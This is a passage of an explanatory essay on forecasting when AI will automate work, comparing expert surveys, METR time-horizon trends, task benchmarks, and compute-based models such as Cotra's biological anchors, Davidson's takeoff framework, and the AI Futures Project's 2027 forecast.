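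People often quote the 2050 date without its condition, which is that the panel agrees by 2100. Including the 20% chance that it won't lowers the overall probability by 2050 to about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if we draw a straight line between the published points. These estimates are approximate because the medians come from separate answers and may not belong to the same expert.

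The LEAP experts therefore expect machines to master office work several years later than the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expect them to master all work, including physical work, at lower cost than people. The LEAP experts answered 16 months later, after a period of rapid progress, so newer information can't easily explain their caution. The LEAP panel also includes economists and policy researchers, and its definition is much more exact. Asking people to picture AI outperforming the 90th-percentile professional in every office occupation may bring more obstacles to mind than asking them about "every task".

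LEAP's method of asking what the panel will agree on has its own risks. In an earlier round, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. It then reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. This was a mistake, because someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" might still think rapid progress has almost no chance. After *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, but panelists still have to forecast one another's opinions as well as the technology.

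### What economists expect to happen to jobs

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, separating what machines will be able to do from what will happen to employment. Respondents read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, gave a probability for each, and forecast the American economy both overall and under each scenario. The scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely it would be adopted, and a capability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

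In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can assist in any home or factory. Economists forecast that even then, 55% of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% today. They attributed about half of this decline, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They expected annual economic growth of around 4%, which is fast but has happened before.

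This is a forecast of high employment twenty years after machines outperform people at most work. The scenario stops short of full automation, so some of the remaining jobs may be ones that machines can't do. But economists also cited slow adoption, regulation and infrastructure shortages as reasons for their general forecasts. Someone who reasons this way and reads FAOL as a question about adoption would naturally give a date many decades after HLMI, which makes the misreading explanation more plausible.

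Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. An expert's forecast of employment in 2050 is therefore a poor guide to what that expert thinks machines will be able to do by then.

### Does it matter who answers?

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, with American adults. More than half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of American workers thought the same of theirs. This gap may partly reflect the groups' different jobs, since software work may well be easier to automate than most. But they also disagreed on a question that wasn't about their own jobs, with 91% of staff and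 39% of adults expecting AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

People who enter AI forecasting contests also tend to expect early dates. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in the previous year's contest gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. The project calls this milestone HLMI as well, although its definition leaves out physical work.

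Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later, so these short-term forecasts don't show whose dates to trust. Two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean for the rest of the economy, and their dates can differ by decades as a result.

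Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to suspect that LEAP's dates for office work are too late. It is much weaker evidence about robots, where forecasts have more often been too early.

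### What can a survey date be used for?

AI Impacts has kept its survey questions almost identical since 2016, so whatever distorts the answers in one round probably distorts them in the next. This makes the surveys good at tracking changes of opinion. The fall in the HLMI date from 2060 to 2042 in about two and a half years is therefore decent evidence that researchers changed their minds, even if neither date is a good forecast.

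Readers can also use the surveys to correct claims about what experts believe. In 2023, even with the wording that produced the latest dates, the median AI researcher gave full automation a 10% chance within 50 years, so it would be wrong to say that researchers dismiss it as fantasy. With the wording that produced the earliest dates, the median researcher gave even odds within 20 years, so most did not expect it within a decade. Both conclusions hold for either wording, so they deserve much more trust than claims that hold for only one.

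The dates also become outdated quickly. The 2024 answers were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they don't reflect anything AI has achieved since they were collected. A new survey would probably produce an earlier HLMI date, but extrapolating the trend in the dates would be unreliable, because one profession's opinions can shift by a decade in a year and then shift back.

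AI Impacts describes its forecasts as rough estimates that call for more careful analysis, but most plans don't need a single date. For example, a government might be deciding whether to train young electricians for careers that will last past 2050. In the original analysis of the 2023 survey, the chance that machines will be able to do all work by about 2050 is 50% based on the HLMI question and 20% based on the FAOL question. Either figure is a good reason to make retraining easy, but not to stop training electricians.

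## Can trends in what AI can do be extended to a date?

Forecasters can measure what successive AI models do and extend the trend, instead of collecting opinions about future machines. They most often use the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Horizons have been doubling every few months. If that pace continues, by the end of 2028 a model would have even odds of completing a year-long software task. How much we can infer from this about all production depends on how METR, which devised the measure, chooses and scores its tasks.

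### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people who knew the field on software and research tasks. METR still does this, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals with about five years of experience to work as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions as the models, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses other figures, such as an expert's estimate.

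Each model then attempts every task six times. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline, which we can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k measures how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

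A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take people two hours. The model itself is usually several times faster than people on tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies from task to task. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would therefore turn only some of its failures into successes.

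Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that, if the trend held and carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Growth then sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

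The full title of the November update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had already warned that its previous set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Timing a week-long task means paying several professionals for a week each. And if a model succeeds at nearly every task in the test, the point where its curve crosses 50% lies beyond the data. For example, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At 3.6 months per doubling, the top of that range is more than a year of progress ahead of the bottom.

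The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reran the calculation while treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this is only about four months of progress. The doubling time could also change if METR timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

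### From 27 hours to a year of work

A full-time year is about 2,000 working hours, and a month is about 167. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every d months, it reaches H hours after

d × log₂(H/27)

months. A month-long task is 2.6 doublings away and a year-long task is 6.2. With d at 3.6, the horizon reaches a month in September 2027 and a year in October 2028.

The pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts). Kinniment and colleagues' figures show no such slowdown yet. For a slower case, we can use the trend since 2019, a doubling every 196 days (METR, 2026).

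A 50% success rate is also far too low for most work. We can estimate horizons at higher success rates with the model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its chance of success halves with every additional h:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take 8.7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks that take about 23 minutes.

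| Task length | Success required | Date if horizons double every 3.6 months | Date if they double every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 50% | September 2027 | April 2028 |
| One month | 80% | March 2028 | March 2029 |
| One month | 99% | July 2029 | July 2031 |
| One year | 50% | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| One year | 80% | March 2029 | February 2031 |
| One year | 99% | July 2030 | June 2033 |

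For a year-long task, these two changes together delay the date by almost five years. The 99% rows are the least certain, because nobody has measured a 99% horizon well. METR expects it to follow a similar trend, but measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few faulty ones would ruin the result, since no model could score above 98% if 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass.

Even so, the dates in the table span about seven years, a narrow range compared with the surveys. The larger uncertainty is about what a model with a one-year horizon could do outside METR's tests.

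### What the horizon leaves out

METR's main tests contain no physical work. A model with a 27-hour horizon on them can't replace a faulty outlet without a robot, though an electrician can do it in half an hour. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends there but very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for one kind of work were a thousandth of that for software but grew at the same rate, it would reach any given length about three years later at the faster pace and more than five years later at the slower one. For robots, the same rate of growth is a large assumption.

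Many real-world tasks also lack answers that a computer can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differ from real work. A program scores all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few require careful use of a scarce resource or carry serious consequences for a single mistake. Companies have improved models at mathematics and coding largely through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can score each attempt. METR's tests therefore probably overrepresent the kind of work on which models improve fastest.

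METR has tried to correct for this by adding tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automatic scoring can overrate AI work even in programming. According to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark.

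Models have also improved quickly on real assignments, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark gives almost no information about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

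OpenAI's figure is much lower than METR's results would suggest, though. With a horizon of 27 hours, the half-life formula gives a 93% chance of success on a three-hour task, about twice OpenAI's figure. The results also vary by task within one company's research, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam converted such data into 80% horizons. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or unsolvable requests, and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A constant 33-fold gap would delay every date by five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would make the delay grow. But his evidence for this covers only a few months at OpenAI, and researchers may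 hand over harder work as their agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

An occupation also differs from a single long task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could work on them in parallel. A receptionist's year may contain thousands of short tasks and no long one, so a longer horizon does little to bring that job closer to automation. METR also times people who are new to each task, as new employees would be. A professional who already knows the project could finish the same work much faster, so a one-year horizon represents less than a year of that professional's output.

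### Two measures closer to paid work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested models on a much wider range of work. They used GPT-4 to pick out tasks in the O\*NET catalogue on which a language model might save at least 10% of the worker's time. They then wrote 12,078 specific examples covering 6,648 of these tasks, and gave each example to five models from a pool of 41. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge them. A score of 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better than an average worker's.

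Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' share of answers scoring at least 7 rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% by 2030, depending on task length. They regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing may slow.

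Success barely fell as tasks got longer. With T as the task's length in minutes, the curve for all models together is

ln(p/(1−p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀T.

With the same models and the same answers, setting p to 50% gives a time horizon of about 100 hours, while setting it to 80% gives less than three seconds. Mertens and colleagues found a slope four times as steep in METR's original data, where a horizon is more meaningful because success falls off around a certain length. In their own data, the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's, but the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. The failure rate is the better guide to full automation. Mertens and colleagues suggest that near-perfect success at the level of an average worker could come by 2035 if progress continues unchanged.

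High success rates on separate tasks are not enough to automate an occupation. If a model had an independent 95% chance of succeeding at each of the roughly 18.5 tasks in an average occupation, it would complete them all once without a failure only 39% of the time. The success rates that Mertens and colleagues found also don't apply to whole occupations, because their study tested only tasks on which a language model might save time. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any group of occupations, at 69%, because the study covered what these workers read and write but not their physical repair work. The study also gave the models all the information they needed, limited answers to 700 words and excluded work that involves opening files or repeated exchanges with other people.

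Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on whole projects. They collected 240 that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development, video animation and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent tested in October 2025 passed on 2.5% of the projects.

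At about the time the best models produced usable answers to more than 70% of the 90-minute text tasks, the best agent could complete 2.5% of the freelance projects. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work the researchers asked for. A freelance project may require a working game or a set of architectural drawings, and one corrupted file can make the whole delivery worthless. The 2.5% figure is also more than a year old, and horizons have grown at least tenfold since early 2025, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a description of current agents. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show how quickly gains on benchmarks turn into finished work.

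### Asking how far the field has come

The economist Robin Hanson prefers a method that needs no benchmark. He asks AI researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield has covered in the past 20 years, and whether progress is speeding up. If the pace is steady and the fraction is f, the whole distance takes 20/f years. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed 5–10% for the areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. This gives a total of 200 to 400 years, of which 20 have passed.

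Other researchers gave similar answers. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* reports that they generally put progress at less than 10%, which implies more than a century to go. Hanson's own median date for human-level AI was roughly 2150, as he wrote in The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans?*

AI Impacts also applied the method to its 2016 survey, in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*. All the answers together implied a date of 2056, and answers about machine learning as a whole, leaving out narrow subfields, implied 2052. But Hanson designed the question for people with long experience, and answers from those with at least 20 years in their subfield implied 2162.

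The method is attractive because it asks researchers what their subfield achieved over the past two decades, and most know more about that than about what the whole economy will look like in 2060. But the division is valid only if progress is steady, and 67% of the respondents in 2016 said it was accelerating. AI Impacts' two pages give conflicting results for Hanson's smaller survey. One reports that 44% saw acceleration, and the other that only one person did.

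METR's figures show how badly Hanson's division can fail. Models' time horizon rose from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. A one-year horizon is 2,000 hours, so models had come 1.3% of the way in 20 months, and Hanson's method would give another 126 years. Measured in doublings, however, they had completed 4.8 of the 11 needed, or 43%, and the same method gives a little over two years.

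Some subfields in Hanson's survey have already progressed faster than the answers implied. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell estimated that 20 years of progress in analogical reasoning had covered 5% of the way to human level. Within about a decade of her estimate, general-purpose language models could solve most of the simple letter-string puzzles researchers had used to study analogy, though human-level analogy covers much more than those puzzles.

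A logarithmic scale may not always be the right one. Counting doublings assumes that each is about as hard as the one before, and that assumption needs its own evidence. Hanson's respondents had to choose their own scale, and a researcher who thinks the last tenth of the way is as hard as all the rest will reasonably report a small fraction.

### When can a trend go beyond its data?

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person takes to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises fairly evenly with each doubling of the time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasting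 when AI will do month-long tasks requires assuming that there is no unusually easy or hard stretch between 27 and 167 hours. Nobody can check this without month-long tasks that both people and models have attempted.

A forecaster also needs a reason to think that the causes of past growth will continue. Reinforcement learning can't keep taking a larger share of computing forever, and the total amount of computing may grow more slowly. AI that speeds up AI research would tend to make growth faster.

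Like forecasts from experience curves, these become less reliable the further ahead they reach. In early 2025, the best horizon was about 110 minutes. Extending the old trend of doubling every seven months would have given about 12 hours by November 2026, less than half of what METR measured. That is decent for a forecast a year and a half ahead, and October 2028 is only slightly further away. But at 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon in 2040 would be a task that takes the world's entire workforce about fifty years. Long before then, there would be no human completion times to compare with.

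The hardest condition to meet is a tested link between the measure and the work we want to forecast. METR's trend supports a forecast about software tasks with checkable answers over about the next two years. Using it to forecast office occupations would require evidence that success on complete projects rises predictably with the horizon, across several generations of models and many lines of work. OpenAI's figures are a start, but they cover seven months of research at one company.

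## How do models of compute, research and investment produce a date?

A trend line shows how fast AI has improved but not why, so it can't be used alone to predict when the pace will change. Some forecasters instead model the causes of progress: the computing power used for AI, the research that makes that computing power more effective, and the investment that pays for both. They estimate how much of these inputs it would take to build a machine that can do human work, then work out when people will have supplied that much. Most of these models cover only cognitive work.

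### Seventy years without success

The simplest model leaves out almost all of this. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked how likely we should consider AGI if we knew little more than how long people had been trying to build it. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, when researchers held a workshop on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College.

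As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains, Davidson treated AI research as a series of trials, for example one per year. Every trial has the same chance of success, but nobody knows what it is, and each failure is evidence that it is low. If p is the probability we would have given to success in the first year, and n years have passed without success, the probability of success within the next m years is

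m / (1/p + n + m − 1).

Davidson's central value for p was 1/300. At the end of 2020, n was 64, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or about 4%. If we also count the six years since 2020 as failures, the same formula gives a 6% chance by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until almost 2400.

The choice of p affects these estimates most. A value of 1/100 gives a 9% chance by 2036, and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%. The definition of a trial also matters. Davidson tried counting researchers' working years and increases in computing instead of calendar years. Both have grown quickly, so the next few years contain many more trials than a similar period in the 1970s. After weighing these versions, Davidson settled on about 8% by 2036, and other plausible choices gave between 1% and 18%.

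A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* objected that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" of AGI, let alone give it a probability, and called the method "useless". Davidson's report partly answers this objection. He based p on how often people had succeeded at comparable things, such as technologies that a serious research field had set out to build and famous mathematical conjectures. This makes p less arbitrary, but someone still has to judge which comparisons are fair. He also meant the result as a starting point, to be revised using evidence of what AI can do, and by 2026 there is a great deal of that evidence.

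### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built a much more detailed model for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also published Davidson's work. The model estimates when *transformative AI* will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI divides her method into two questions: how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford that much.

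Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation the training would take. A human brain does very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person reaches the age of 32 in about a billion seconds, so a brain does about 10²⁴ operations in learning to be an adult. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries did about 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to estimates between these two. For these, she assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain and estimated how much training it would need if machine learning kept following its known patterns. The result depends on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback. A network that learns by predicting words gets feedback after each word, while one that learns to run a company might get none for months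 and need far more computation.

Cotra weighted these estimates and combined them into a probability distribution over the amount of computation needed. To convert amounts into years, she projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and how much the biggest spender would pay.

Round numbers close to hers can illustrate the second step. Suppose training takes 10³⁴ operations with today's algorithms, and the biggest budget buys 10²⁶. The gap is a factor of 100 million, or 26.6 doublings. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years and budgets double every two, the gap shrinks by 0.9 doublings a year. Algorithms that improve by 30% a year add 0.38, for a total of 1.28. Closing the gap then takes 26.6/1.28, or about 21 years.

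Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors*, in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten, gives the report's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Two years later, Cotra revised her own probabilities to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, according to a summary of her post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). In the same post, she recalls that her 2020 probability for 2036 was about 15%, less than half the new figure. Her estimates rose because she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, AI had progressed surprisingly fast, and she thought it more likely that training with quick feedback would be enough.

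The amount of computation needed has the widest range of any input, spanning 17 orders of magnitude. But the largest known error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that algorithms improved by about 200% a year, while the model assumed 30%. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input. In the example above, replacing 30% with 200% reduces the wait from 21 years to 11.

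Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach. He argued that a brain and a computer program use computation so differently that the amount one needs is not a reliable guide to the amount the other needs. The amount depends on the algorithm, and nobody knew what the algorithm would be. Some evidence supports him. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. That is about twenty times the figure for a human childhood and youth, yet GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs.

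Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied by defending a more modest use of the model in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for ruling things out. If companies will be able to afford the compute this century even under very high biological estimates, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI is hundreds of years away. This defence is reasonable, but it gives up on the median date, which is the number people quote.

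### When AI helps to build AI

Cotra's model has a single threshold, and systems below it don't speed up progress towards it. In practice, AI that could do only a fifth of office work would already attract investment and help researchers. Davidson (2023) added these effects in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate 100%.

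The central quantity in his model is *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Companies raise effective compute by buying chips and paying researchers, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks. Automating tasks in the general economy raises output and leads investors to spend more on AI, while automating tasks in chip and algorithm design raises effective compute further.

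In a summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson defines the *effective FLOP gap* (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) as

G = E₁₀₀ / E₂₀,

where E₁₀₀ is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks and E₂₀ the amount needed for 20% of them. His best guess for G was 10,000. He filled in the shares between by interpolation. If effective compute grew tenfold a year with no help from AI, crossing the gap would take four years. With the feedback included, Davidson expected about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*.

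G sets the length of the transition, but the date of full automation depends more on E₁₀₀, for which Davidson had to rely on the same kind of reasoning as Cotra. If E₁₀₀ is held fixed, a larger G makes the transition longer but brings full automation sooner, because AI reaches 20% at a lower level of effective compute and so starts helping researchers earlier.

### How the last tasks hold back the rest

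Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and all ten have to be done. If AI learns to do eight of them instantly and for free, the researchers can spend all their time on the remaining two and finish projects five times as fast. Further improvement in the AI's performance on its eight tasks would not let them finish any faster.

Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, as in the example, it can't make up for it at all. If AI does a share a of equally important tasks in unlimited quantity and people divide their time evenly among the rest, output rises by a factor of

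1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

for any σ below 1.

| Share of tasks automated | Largest rise in output if σ is 0 | Largest rise in output if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

A simple version of Davidson's feedback shows how these limits affect a date. Suppose effective compute initially grows tenfold a year, with half of that growth coming from more chips and half from better algorithms. AI speeds up only the algorithmic progress. Each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do another 20% of tasks, so going from 20% to 100% takes four such increases. That takes four years without feedback. With feedback, it takes about two and a half years if σ is 0, and a little under two if σ is 0.5.

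Suppose that the last fifth of the tasks turn out to be harder than expected and need another thousandfold increase in effective compute. At the old pace this would add three years. With AI already doing 80% of the research tasks, it adds one year if σ is 0 and about three months if σ is 0.5. Bottlenecks therefore limit output severely but delay the date by less than one might think, as long as the remaining tasks need only more effective compute. If one of them needs something else, such as a year of waiting for an experiment to finish, help with the other tasks doesn't shorten the wait.

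The most likely bottleneck in AI research is computing power for experiments. Critics of fast feedback argue that a laboratory with a million AI researchers would still have to wait for the same chips. Davidson replied in 2025 that very capable researchers could get more from each chip by choosing experiments better and running them at a smaller scale. That year, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu analyzed data from four AI companies and found that researchers and computing power were good substitutes under one way of counting experiments but strict complements under another. These models' dates depend on how well researchers can substitute for computing power, but the data seem too limited to settle that question.

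### Epoch AI's GATE model

In Davidson's model, investment speeds up by a fixed rule once AI is impressive enough for investors to notice. Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues at Epoch AI instead model investment as a choice in *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025). An economy-wide decision-maker divides each year's output between consumption and spending on chips, AI research and ordinary capital, so as to do as well as possible over time.

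Effective compute plays the same role as in Davidson's model. The largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and the stock of chips determines how much of each task it does. A task can therefore be automatable in principle while people still do it because there are too few chips. This is the limit on "all at once" automation discussed earlier. Tasks complement one another. Spending too fast costs extra because chip factories take time to build.

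Users of GATE have to supply the effective compute needed for full automation, and this number affects the date more than anything else. GATE is better suited to exploring the consequences of that number, such as how output and wages might change on the way to full automation, than to estimating it.

The obvious criticism of GATE is that its investors know how much full automation will be worth and when it will come. In the default version, they therefore spend far more on AI, and far earlier, than real investors have. To address this, Epoch AI's researchers added an option in which investors are unsure how much computation full automation will take. These investors spend more cautiously, so full automation comes later.

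### A forecast of 2027

The most prominent recent forecast of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

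This was an abrupt change. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher sooner than anyone else in the group, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group had also been changing the main input to its forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still used time horizons to predict when companies would prefer AI to their human programmers. Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of one year for this milestone, down from three. By summer, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered having to choose a required horizon a huge weakness, since nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any is. They preferred to estimate how much AI already speeds up programmers. They estimate how long u − 1 takes to double, where u is the speed-up and a value of 1 means no help, and extend the trend until it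 reaches the level at which programmers are no longer needed.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They then tried several ways of deriving a date from that figure.

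| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each gain in capability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
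| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates fall within about a year and a half of one another, but this agreement is weaker support than it looks because the methods share evidence. Most depend on data from Anthropic, and more than one depends on staff reports of their own productivity.

I'd be even more careful with the last row.

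Even in the most aggressive version of the model, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. Keeping only the runs that match therefore selects the model's most extreme runs, whose other settings may also be wrong. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

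Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of the change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asks why forecasters needed METR's report, since AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

Ramez Naam's criticism is about the evidence from real work. He says the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario implied. Moving from time horizons to measured speed-ups partly answers this criticism, because a speed-up at a company already reflects how messy its work is, but this only helps if the speed-up has been measured well.

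### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's estimate affects the date more than any other input. Lifland's own median moved from about 2030 to 2027, largely because of it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing researchers and studying internal data.

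Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index measures progress by combining many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

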